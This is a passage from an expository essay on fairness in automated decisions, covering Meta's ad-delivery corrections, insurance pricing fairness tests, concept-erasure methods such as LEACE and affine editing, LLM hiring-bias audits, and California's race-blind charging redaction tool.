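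Facebook removed the inputs it had promised to remove, and Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse it of breaking the agreement, but the tool found much the same people without them. The researchers also criticize a rule that the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in 2019. It would have given companies a defense against some discrimination claims if none of their model's inputs was a substitute or close proxy for a protected characteristic and the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk. Like California's definition of a proxy, this input-by-input check can miss inputs that reveal a protected characteristic only in combination.

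### Correcting the ads with estimated race

The next settlement, in June 2022, took the opposite approach. It resolved a lawsuit in which the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the Special Ad Audience algorithm itself discriminated by race and sex. Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped using the tool for housing ads and agreed to measure who saw those ads and correct any imbalance. It began doing this in January 2023 with its Variance Reduction System. According to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta later extended the system to employment and credit ads.

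The system compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of the audience that was eligible to see the ad. It adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halves the total. If men and women should each receive half the views but men receive 40 percent and women 60 percent, the result is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1, so a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles. It estimates their race from surname and zip code, so it uses zip codes to correct the differences even though the 2019 settlement had banned them as an input.

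When an ad's delivery drifts too far from its target, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the component that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual's race or sex. It receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the imbalance, and Meta has trained it to choose the adjustment most likely to reduce that imbalance. As with the discrimination-free price, the attribute guides the system without being an input to each decision. But the insurance formula removes a guess about the group, whereas Meta's system steers the results toward a target, probably by using traces of race and sex in the user summary.

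Imana and colleagues tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads, labeling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the correction on. Half the pairs measured race and half measured sex. In all 18 race pairs, the racial imbalance was above 10 percent without the correction and below 10 percent with it, and in 15 of them the corrected imbalance was below 5 percent. The researchers had to estimate Meta's targets from the average results of the corrected ads, which makes those ads look closer to target. The raw audience figures are less open to this objection. An ad for a hair product went to an audience that was 60 to 65 percent Black without the correction and 43 to 44 percent Black with it. When the researchers labeled the same ad as an employment or credit ad, where the settlement does not bind Meta, the audience was 55 to 60 percent Black.

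On average, corrected ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12 percent. In four of six pairs for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. Imana and colleagues blame Meta's design, because splitting an ad's budget between groups reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did. They also criticize the settlement for counting views instead of people, since showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

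### Which predictors are legitimate

People who defend leaving the attribute out can accept all this evidence and still deny that every remaining link between the attribute and the result is unfair. In the mileage example, group 1 pays more on average even under the discrimination-free price. If driving farther causes more accidents, many people would see nothing wrong with the difference.

*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) develops this reply with a small model. A customer's expected cost equals one permitted characteristic, X₁. A second permitted characteristic, X₂, affects only how widely claims vary around that cost. The protected attribute, D, adds no information about claims once both are known, but it has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂. The obvious price is X₁, which the insurer would charge whether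 or not it knew D, so the price doesn't rely on a guess about the customer's group.

This price still fails the three most common tests of fairness between groups. It fails statistical parity, which requires every group to have the same distribution of prices, because X₁ is correlated with the attribute. It fails equalized odds, which requires customers with equal claims to have the same distribution of prices in every group. It also fails predictive parity, which requires customers who pay the same price to have the same distribution of claims in every group, because it leaves out X₂, which affects how widely claims vary and is closely related to the attribute.

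Statistical parity would also treat competing insurers differently. If X₁ were unrelated to the attribute among another company's customers, that company could charge X₁ as its price and the first could not, even though the risks were identical. Lindholm and colleagues note that European Commission guidelines explicitly allow insurers to use a predictor like X₁. Dwork and colleagues object to parity for a separate reason, that a company can achieve equal rates while choosing the wrong members of a group, possibly to prove a point.

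The reply works only if X₁ is a legitimate predictor, and the data cannot establish that. Suppose that members of group 1 drive farther because landlords near the city center have refused to rent to them. An actuary and a critic who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether to use mileage. The actuary can point out that the extra miles still cause extra accidents, and the critic can answer that the higher premium adds to the harm of the discrimination that sent these drivers to the suburbs. If mileage is also treated as a protected characteristic, the discrimination-free price in that example becomes 170 for everyone. The same argument arises over prior offenses in the Florida records, which predict rearrest but may also reflect where the police patrol.

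Lindholm and colleagues leave the choice to law or to "societal norms and preferences". Dwork and colleagues build it into their definition of fairness, which requires a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly. Someone first has to assign every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1, based on how much they differ for the task. In one version of the rule, the probabilities of any outcome for two people may differ by no more than their distance. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance of approval, the other must have at least a 60 percent chance. Within those limits, the lender can choose whichever rule makes the most money.

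This can prevent the use of a proxy even when nobody has identified it as one. If two applicants differ only in musical taste and the distance between them is zero, the lender must give them the same chances, whatever their tastes suggest about their race. But this protection depends on who sets the distances. Dwork and colleagues want the distances to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose them or a civil rights organization would propose them. A lender that set its own distances would have a financial reason to treat every profitable difference between applicants as relevant.

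## The case for training or editing a model to ignore the attribute

Dwork and colleagues' rule requires someone to set distances in advance, and redaction requires someone to list the proxies. Supporters of learned suppression would intervene later, inside the model. A model that treats applicants differently because of race has to infer their race first, so editing that inference could work regardless of which clues the model used.

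Deleting the Morehouse alumni network from a résumé also removes evidence about the applicant's education. An edit inside the model could keep that evidence and block only the inference about race. The same edit could also block inferences about race from a surname, a volunteer job, or a combination of ten weak hints that no redactor would think to list.

This argument assumes that the model's bias runs through an internal representation of race, and that designers can find that representation and alter it without damaging much else. If a model had learned to favor the word "Morehouse" without linking it to race, editing its representation of race would not change that bias.

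In experiments with anonymized Singaporean résumés, Tan and colleagues tested a lighter remedy by asking models to briefly explain each decision. On average, the deviation from an even-handed result rose slightly, from 0.201 to 0.222 when models compared two candidates and from 0.702 to 0.759 when they scored and shortlisted candidates. The researchers concluded that an effective remedy probably requires changing the model and the system around it, not just the prompt.

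### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds suppression in while a model learns its task. One part of the model, the encoder, turns each input into a list of numbers, and another part, the predictor, turns those numbers into an output. Designers add a separate network, the adversary, which receives the encoder's numbers and tries to predict the attribute A. Training alternates between improving the adversary's predictions and adjusting the encoder and predictor to minimize

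L_task − λ L_adversary.

Each L is a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, and λ is a positive number that the designers choose. Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the adversary does worse. The designers need to know A for the training examples, but after training they can discard the adversary and use the model without knowing A.

In the insurance example, when x only helped to guess a customer's group, ordinary training led to prices of 180 and 120 rather than a flat price of 150, because the unequal prices lowered the average squared error by 900. If an adversary now guesses the group from the price, and its loss is its remaining uncertainty in bits, that loss is 0.72 with the unequal prices and 1 with the flat price. The flat price gives a lower total loss once λ × 0.28 exceeds 900, so λ has to be above roughly 3,240. The method does not determine λ,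 so the designers must decide how much accuracy to give up.

The method has a problem if x also has a legitimate use. Suppose x = a means high mileage, which adds 40 to any customer's costs. The discrimination-free prices of 190 and 150 reveal a driver's mileage as fully as 220 and 120, which include a guess about the group, so the adversary's loss is the same for both pairs. Training leads to 220 and 120 when λ is small and to a flat price of 170 when it is large, but never to 190 and 150. The penalty applies to every link between price and group, including the link that comes from real accidents.

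### Linear concept erasure

Designers can also edit the representations of an already trained model. One method, RLACE, still uses an adversary. As *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it, RLACE trains a linear predictor to recover the concept and a restricted linear transformation to prevent that recovery. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) later replaced this adversarial training with a formula that ran about a hundred times faster in their tests.

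LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) rests on a theorem about linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a representation by a fixed weight and add up the results to get a score. Belrose and colleagues proved that if every group has the same average representation, no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower loss than a constant guess. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better than a constant guess.

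The proof that equal averages are enough covers convex losses, for which the average loss on several scores is never less than the loss on their average. Replacing everyone's score with their group's average score therefore cannot increase the loss. If the groups have the same average representation, they also have the same average score, so this replacement gives everyone the same score, and a constant guess is at least as good as the classifier.

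To make the averages equal, LEACE first "whitens" the data, rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction. It then finds the directions along which the attribute and the representation are correlated, removes them, and converts the result back to the original scale. The complete formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]),

where W does the whitening, P picks out the directions to remove and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Among all linear edits that equalize the averages, this one changes the data least, measured by average squared distance. With only two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

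Suppose a representation contains just two numbers, years of experience and hair length. Men average 11 years and 15 cm, and women average 5 years and 35 cm. There are equally many of each, and within each sex experience typically varies by 3 years and hair by 10 cm, independently of each other. LEACE first computes a score for how male each applicant's data looks:

t = (years − 8)/12 − (hair − 25)/40.

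It then subtracts 6t from the applicant's years and adds 20t to the hair length. The average man has t = 0.5 and the average woman has t = −0.5, so both end up with 8 years and 25 cm.

Equal averages do not hide everything. Imagine a number that is 0 for every woman, 2 for a third of men and −1 for the other men. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but anyone could identify every man by checking whether the number differs from 0. The raw number also helps with guessing, because a random man has a lower value than a random woman two times in three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that a linear score can still rank people by group when the groups' averages are equal. Belrose and colleagues themselves conjecture that erasing a concept against every possible nonlinear classifier is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

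The researchers tested LEACE on short biographies, using a language model called BERT to represent each text and a classifier to predict the person's profession. For each profession, they compared the shares of its women and men whom the classifier identified correctly. Before the edit, the typical difference was 0.198, and it tended to favor whichever sex was more common in the profession. Afterwards it was 0.084, and the classifier's accuracy had fallen only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations, it recovered much of the disparity from the information that remained. The difference rose to 0.158, and accuracy rose to 78.1 percent.

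### Affine concept editing

LEACE suits models like BERT, which can condense a text into one list of numbers. A chat model produces a separate list for each piece of the text, and developers rarely have labels showing where in the text each concept appears. Karvonen and Marks therefore used a related method, affine concept editing, to suppress the influence of race and gender on hiring decisions.

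The researchers ran models on short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, in versions that signaled different races and genders. At each layer, they computed the difference between two groups' average activations. They divided each number in this difference by how much that number usually varies, which reduced the damage to some models, and then scaled the result to length one to get a direction, u.

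The position of an activation v along this direction is ⟨v, u⟩, which one gets by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The neutral point b is halfway between the positions of the two group averages. When the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

If the White average along u is 4 and the Black average is 2, then b is 3. An activation at 3.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 2.1 moves up by 0.9, so both end at 3. The part of each activation at right angles to u stays the same. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every piece of text at every layer, for race and gender together.

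A simpler edit sets each activation's component along the direction to 0. In early trials, this worked on two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large.

Affine editing lacks LEACE's guarantee. After dividing by the usual variation, u generally no longer points along the line between the two group averages, so the averages can still differ after the edit, even on the scenarios used to compute u. Résumés may also differ from those scenarios in ways that affect how well the edit works. The case for affine editing therefore depends on its test results.

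### Bias that returned with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns. With a simple prompt that included an instruction against bias, interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by less than two percentage points in all four open models they tested.

They then added an employer's name, job locations and a description of company culture from its public careers page. The instructions against bias stayed in place, but the race gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points with Meta's material. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

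Meta's page included language about people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the bias. The researchers deleted that language and the gaps remained. They also found gaps in the same direction with material from Palantir and General Motors.

Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the race gap with Meta's material, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. The written reasoning did not reveal the cause, as keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender. The researchers also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity, and again found no mention. For one of these résumés, from a military technology specialist, the model recommended interviewing the applicant when the name was Tamika Williams, calling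 the skills transferable, but recommended rejection when the name was Todd Baker, citing a lack of modern technology-company experience.

Affine editing reduced the gaps in the four open models, usually to under one point and always to below 2.5 points. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college. The researchers tested this by adding a line about an alumni network to anonymized résumés. The network was at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit largely removed that gap.

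This is the best evidence for the argument from proxies. Colleges can also signal prestige or region, but the researchers had derived the race direction from unrelated scenarios. If the models had been responding only to prestige, editing that direction should not have reduced the bias much. The bias therefore seems to have depended on something close to a representation of race, at least in these models.

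The edit had a modest cost on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it sometimes changed how many applicants the model accepted:

| Model | MMLU score, before → after | Interview rate with realistic prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
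| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation is hard to accept for Gemma-3 12B, whose interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising everyone to the rate of the most favored applicants would add about six points to the overall rate if the race gap were 12 points, and another six if the gender gap were just as large. The edit therefore probably made this model more lenient in general. The researchers also had no independent judgment of which applicants deserved interviews, so they could not test whether the edited models chose better candidates.

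The experiments covered only Black and White applicants, men and women, and one line of work, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. They also did not compare editing with fine-tuning. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt to edit race that reduced bias in two small models by about half but worked poorly when the prompt format changed. Any such edit requires access to a model's activations, so employers can't use it with commercial models unless the developers apply it.

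### Later models

Later studies have tested newer models for the same bias but have not tested the edit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in a typically Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no significant gap, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026.

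Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training first reversed the bias and then brought some models closer to neutrality. If so, ordinary training can do much of what Karvonen and Marks did with an edit. But Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their prompts did not include the long descriptions of company culture that had brought out larger gaps.

The results also show that a small gap can hide many changed decisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the name changed the decision in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or about 15 percent, but the gap was only 3 points because most of those changes canceled out. Some of them may reflect particular names rather than race. Karvonen and Marks report gaps in interview rates, so an edited model with a gap of one point could be changing many more than 1 percent of individual decisions.

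Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reused the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study to test seven models that reasoned before answering. They looked for biases that a model's reasoning cited in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. They found such biases favoring women in five models and favoring Black applicants in five, with effects of about 3 to 5 points. But Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of its initial responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1.

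A model's answers can also look neutral while biased associations remain inside it. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction that represents expertise in three small models. They found it by comparing activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with activations for statements by novices. Pushing Gemma-2 2B one way along this direction raised its hiring rate from 50 to 75 percent, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 25 percent. Race, gender and socioeconomic status affected where people fell along the direction, sometimes even when the models' outputs showed no disparity. These hidden differences could explain why a bias that is absent with a simple prompt appears with a longer one, although Fuentes and Mueller did not test this. The differences also strengthen the case for acting on the model's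 internals instead of waiting for biased answers.

### The hair-length objection

The main objection to training a model to ignore an attribute is that it can penalize people for not resembling their own group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examined methods that use A to reduce outcome disparity during training but not to make decisions. If other inputs reveal A completely, a flexible enough model can reconstruct it and apply any rule that uses it, such as a lower bar for women, without receiving A as an input. If they reveal A only in part, the model has to rely on how closely people resemble each group.

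Lipton and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 invented job applicants. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women 5, and the women tended to have longer hair. Past employers had hired only on experience. The researchers applied an existing method that equalizes hiring rates without using sex as an input when making decisions, and it did so by rewarding long hair. As a result, several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have won, and several long-haired men with less experience gained jobs.

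The same thing happened with data on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's program in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. They then trained one model on the altered data and a second with the equalizing method. The other inputs predicted sex only weakly. A predictor based on them had an AUC of 0.59, meaning that it ranked a random member of one sex above a random member of the other 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even so, of the 43 applicants whom only the first model admitted, five were women with characteristics more typical of male applicants. Many of the applicants whom only the second model admitted were men with characteristics more typical of female applicants.

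Lipton and colleagues recommend using the attribute openly. An employer who wants equal hiring rates can rank men and women separately and hire the strongest from each list. This is the most accurate rule for any chosen pair of hiring rates, because any other selection would pass over a stronger candidate for a weaker one of the same sex. It also never ranks one woman below another because of her hair. In the admissions data, it brought women's admission rate to 78.3 percent of men's and was no less accurate than the equalizing method, which could not get beyond 77.6 percent. It could make the rates almost equal by giving up less than one further percentage point of accuracy. But it requires knowing each applicant's sex when the decision is made, which a policy of ignoring sex is meant to avoid.

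### Erasing identity without equalizing results

The best reply is that a model can ignore sex without hiring men and women at equal rates. Lipton and colleagues argue against methods that push men's and women's outcomes closer together, and they acknowledge that their argument does not directly apply to other standards, such as equality of opportunity. In the hair-length example, the original rule considered only experience, so applicants with the same experience had the same chance whatever their sex. A method that targets the influence of sex would have had nothing to correct.

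This reply does not defend every form of learned suppression. Training against an adversary that predicts the group from the output pushes the model toward equal results, as in the flat insurance price example. LEACE can also reproduce the problem. In the earlier example with experience and hair, if two women each have 12 years of experience, LEACE changes this to 11.5 years for the woman with 35 cm of hair and 8.5 years for the woman with 15 cm. LEACE isn't given their sex, so the amount it subtracts depends on how male each woman's data looks.

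If the designers instead fitted the edit to pairs of applicants with identical experience, the averages for men and women would differ only in hair length. The edit would set everyone's hair to 25 cm and leave both women with 12 years of experience. Karvonen and Marks similarly took their directions from scenarios that varied race and gender but kept the rest of the case the same. Demir and colleagues' training on matched prompts has the same advantage.

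Matching protects only the features that the designers hold constant. If the scenarios with typically Black names also use a different writing style, the race direction may include writing style, and the edit may then suppress something the employer needs to judge. The representation can also be harder to isolate in a real model than hair length is in a two-column table. For example, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that newly trained classifiers could still recover the original gender after several simpler edits to Llama-2-7B.

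In the hair-length example, men would get more job offers even after a perfect edit, because they have more experience. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that trying to close such a gap without asking what caused it can be ineffective or make the injustice worse. The cause also matters when an employer leaves the gap alone, as with mileage in the insurance example. Women might have less experience because earlier employers refused to hire them.

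## Can a redacted attribute be recovered? Police reports and résumés

Editing a model's internals can change more than its designers intended, and outsiders can't easily check the result. Anyone can inspect a redacted document, but redaction works only if readers can't infer the missing information from what remains. Researchers have measured how often readers can recover that information from redacted police reports and résumés.

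### Race-blind charging in California

In 2022 California unanimously passed a law requiring every prosecutor's office in the state to base its initial charging decisions on redacted police reports. The California Department of Justice (2024) told offices to take particular care with routine cases, because implicit bias is most likely when prosecutors make many quick decisions. A prosecutor first reads the report's redacted narrative of the incident and records an initial decision on whether to file charges. The prosecutor then reviews all the evidence, including the original report, and makes a final decision.

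The law covers explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, people's names, and descriptions of skin color or complexion. Deleting these is difficult because "Will" may be a name or a verb, and "black" may describe a suspect or a car. The state encouraged offices to automate this with AI. The most common tool is bc2, which Walia and colleagues built and tested.

bc2 first converts a report, which may be a poor scan, into plain text. GPT-4.1 then picks out the narratives and, in a separate request, replaces race-related details with labels in brackets. "B/M", police shorthand for a Black male, becomes "[a Race 1 male]". A victim's name becomes "[Victim 1]" throughout, so the prosecutor can still follow who did what. The program then compares the new text with the original and starts again if the model has changed too much outside the brackets. It also removes details that the law does not mention,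 including addresses, neighborhoods, businesses, hairstyles and eye color.

Of California's 58 counties, 29 told the researchers they used bc2, 17 used something else, five were not complying and seven did not answer. The San Bernardino County District Attorney built its own system after concluding that relying on an outside academic institution did not appear to comply with data-security laws.

Seventeen offices sent figures on their use of bc2 in 2025. They referred about 164,000 cases for blind review and completed 119,030, almost half of them in Los Angeles. In the other offices, the most common reason a review could not go ahead, in about 3,700 cases, was that the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. Better software would not help if the prosecutor had already heard about the arrest from a colleague. Missed redactions stopped about 1,100 reviews.

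### How often the software misses something

To test bc2, Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states through public records requests. For the main test, they kept 1,067 reports with long narratives and no earlier redactions. They used a more capable model, GPT-5.5, to search for anything bc2 had missed, and counted even one missed word in a 10,000-word narrative as a failure. By this standard, 3.3 percent of narratives still contained something the law requires offices to remove, compared with 98.2 percent before redaction. The failure rate rose to 6.7 percent when they included locations, which bc2 targets but the law does not require offices to remove.

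General privacy software did much worse. It does not look for exactly the same information as bc2, but all these tools try to remove names:

| Method | Narratives with at least one name left |
|---|---|
| No redaction | 97.8% |
| bc1, the team's tool from 2019 | 95.5% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% |
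| bc2, current version | 2.1% |

The comparison somewhat favors bc2. Its developers studied the first version's mistakes on these reports, such as its frequent failure to notice abbreviations like "W/F", rewrote their instructions to GPT-4.1, and then tested the new version on the same reports. Walia and colleagues acknowledge that the current version's true error rate may therefore be higher. The comparison also puts bc1 at a disadvantage, because bc1 needs to be adjusted to each police department's reports and wasn't adjusted to these.

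GPT-5.5 may miss some of the same things as GPT-4.1, so the researchers used human judgments to correct its error estimates. But people reviewed only 103 documents, and only 25 of those had narratives as long as the ones in the main test. GPT-5.5 also sometimes wrongly flagged a person's height or the name of a highway. The 3.3 percent figure is probably about right, but the evidence doesn't support precision to a tenth of a percent.

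Prosecutors' offices reported a much lower rate of incomplete redaction, 0.698 percent, based on 1,138 misses among all the reports that bc2 processed. But those reports include about 93,000 from Los Angeles, which did not break down its failed reviews. Without Los Angeles, the rate is 1.6 percent. Offices probably also counted differently, since Contra Costa reported 678 misses in about 18,000 cases and San Luis Obispo reported two in about 11,000. The counts also leave out any misses that prosecutors did not notice.

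### Guessing race from a correctly redacted report

Even a perfect redaction may leave proxies for race. To find out how much they reveal, Walia and colleagues used 1,445 reports that each involved one arrested person and stated their race. About 55 percent of those arrested were White and 36 percent were Black.

The model Grok 4.3 read each narrative and looked for many kinds of clue, such as names, neighborhoods, clothing, religion and way of speaking. It scored each kind it found from 0 to 100 for how strongly the clue suggested that the person was not White. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict race from the scores. To imitate redaction, they retrained the statistical model without the scores for whatever a redactor would delete.

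They measured success by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and calculated it within each county because a prosecutor already knows which county a case comes from.

| Information available | Within-county AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The whole narrative | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| What remains after the redactions the law requires | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| What remains after bc2's redactions | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
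| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offense | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

No redaction could bring the AUC below about 0.529, because a prosecutor has to know the alleged offense. After the legally required redactions, the AUC is still 0.173 above that floor. bc2's extra redactions lower it by 0.075, so they remove

(0.702 − 0.627) / (0.702 − 0.529) ≈ 43 percent

of the signal that the law leaves behind. Walia and colleagues report 43.1 percent, which is consistent with these rounded figures. They give no confidence interval for it, and the uncertainty in each AUC suggests that it could be considerably higher or lower.

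By the same arithmetic, the required redactions remove about 41 percent of all the avoidable signal in the original narrative, and bc2 removes about 66 percent. *Blind Charging*, the Computational Policy Lab's earlier description of the project, said that redaction obscured race "close to the theoretical limit". The new results are less encouraging, although they come from a different test and a much wider range of police departments.

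Deleting more would eventually remove evidence. Walia and colleagues give the example of a victim quoted in African-American Vernacular English. A prosecutor may need the exact words, and a paraphrase could change their meaning. Replacing a street name with "[Street 1]" loses less information, because readers can still tell that two events happened in the same place.

The experiment may overstate how much information about race remains after redaction. Grok scored every kind of clue from the unredacted narrative, so if the text said that a suspect was Black, this could have influenced the score for the suspect's clothing. Withholding only the score for explicit mentions of race would not remove that influence. A simple check would be to have Grok score the redacted narratives instead.

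A better guesser might still recover more. When the researchers replaced Grok's scores with embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize a text's meaning, the AUC for unredacted narratives was only 0.673. Those narratives often state the person's race outright, so the low AUC reflects a weak predictor, which Walia and colleagues attribute to the small number of reports. Someone who tried only embeddings on redacted reports and got a similar AUC could easily have concluded that little information about race remained. An experienced local prosecutor may also recognize clues that Grok does not.

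### Does blinding change who gets charged?

None of these figures measures whether redaction changes charging decisions. Studies of racial bias in charging have produced mixed results, and if race does not influence prosecutors in a particular office, hiding it will not make their decisions fairer.

*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023) describes a registered randomized trial, planned for about 49,000 cases at five sites. The main question is whether blind review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. Software would assign each case either to ordinary review or to a blind first review followed by a full one. Prosecutors who changed their decision at the second stage would have to explain why.

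The trial also tested whether prosecutors who read about "[Suspect 1]" instead of a named person feel less empathy and charge more people of every race. The trial had ended by September 2026, but Walia and colleagues gave no results.

A finding of no effect would be hard to interpret. The researchers calculated that if Black and Hispanic people had been charged 2.75 percentage points more often than White people, and blinding removed nine tenths of that gap, the trial had about an 81 percent chance of detecting the change. It could easily miss a smaller effect. Prosecutors might also have guessed race from the remaining clues, or assumed it. Walia and colleagues suggest that in a county where most arrested people belong to one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor might imagine every anonymous suspect as a member of that group and treat them all more harshly. The racial gap could then close without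 anyone being treated more fairly.

Even a clear success would apply only to the prosecutor's decision. The law review article *Justice without Sight?* argues that the law cannot undo whatever shaped a case before it reached the prosecutor, such as which neighborhoods the police patrolled.

### What anonymous résumés reveal

Résumés have fewer unavoidable facts than police reports but more detail about a person's life. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteer work and hobbies that suggested the applicant's gender and membership in one of four ethnic groups. One version for a Malay man listed English and Malay, the martial art silat, and crowd control during Friday prayers at a mosque.

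Models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997, and scored between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. An F1 score reflects both how many members of a group a model finds and how often it is right when it names that group, and a perfect score is 1. The test was easy because the prompt told models to make their best guess from stereotypes. Once they had seen all the details, 32 human volunteers did just as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

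When Tan and colleagues removed everything except the languages, Gemini 3 Flash still identified ethnicity with a score of about 0.97. Removing the languages as well reduced the score to 0.13. Chen and Xiao point out that an employer cannot conclude from this that deleting the languages line alone would hide ethnicity, because Tan and colleagues always removed languages last and so never tested the other details without them.

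Chen and Xiao addressed this gap using Australian résumés that all listed English as the only language. The rest of the text contained hints of an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, at three levels of obviousness. All nine models identified every background correctly from the most obvious hints. With the faintest hints, their success rates ranged from 8.6 to 69 percent, but they still usually named a background instead of answering that they could not tell.

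Deleting the languages line is therefore not enough, at least when applicants describe their community activities in detail. Deleting the whole "additional information" section would have worked in both studies, because the researchers put all the clues there. Real applicants also reveal their background through their schools, past employers and prizes, which a hiring company has better reasons to keep in the résumé.

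Sometimes the clues come from the software that writes the résumé. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave language models anonymous profiles of German job seekers, attached various invented names and asked for a résumé. They then deleted the names and converted masculine and feminine job titles to a common form. A simple classifier based only on which words appeared could still tell the men's résumés from the women's, with an AUC of 0.900 for résumés written by GPT-4o-mini and 0.915 for those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

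The most useful clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often wrote *Fachmann*, literally "specialist man". The researchers had changed *Fachmann* and its feminine equivalent, *Fachfrau*, to the same neutral form, but that form still differed from *Fachkraft*. The classifier could hardly detect whether the name was German or Turkish, with AUCs of 0.499 and 0.540. Leininger and colleagues recommend leaving the name out of the request when a model writes the résumé, because the name may already have affected the wording by the time an employer deletes it.

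### When an audit forces a choice

A model that can identify someone's background may not act on it, and studies differ on whether models do. Tan and colleagues found that résumés with Chinese and Caucasian details generally did better than those with Malay and Indian details. Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on scores, and warned that one common way of testing for bias can show a large effect where none exists.

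In that kind of test, a model compares two résumés and has to choose one. Chen and Xiao paired each résumé with a version that lacked the "additional information" section, and presented the pair in both orders. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94 percent of comparisons. When the prompt didn't allow ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first.

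Forcing models to choose a winner also made them appear biased against minorities, an effect that disappeared once they could declare ties. When forced to choose, they selected minority applicants at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, less than half the 0.8 that the American four-fifths rule treats as acceptable. For example, the ratio would be this low if minority résumés won 28 of every 100 contests and Anglo résumés won 72.

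A forced choice has this effect because it records which résumé the model prefers but not by how much. Suppose a model would score one résumé at 80.1 and the other at 80.0. If it has to pick one, it may pick the first every time, even though the difference is trivial. An employer who must choose between two equal candidates could still face this problem, but a company that uses a model to score applicants, or to reject the clearly unqualified, would not see a bias nearly as large as 0.39 suggests.

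This cannot explain all of Tan and colleagues' results. Their prompt for head-to-head comparisons told models to declare a tie if the candidates were equally suitable, although they call the comparison a forced choice. They also ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels out a simple preference for the first résumé.

### Why the two studies disagree

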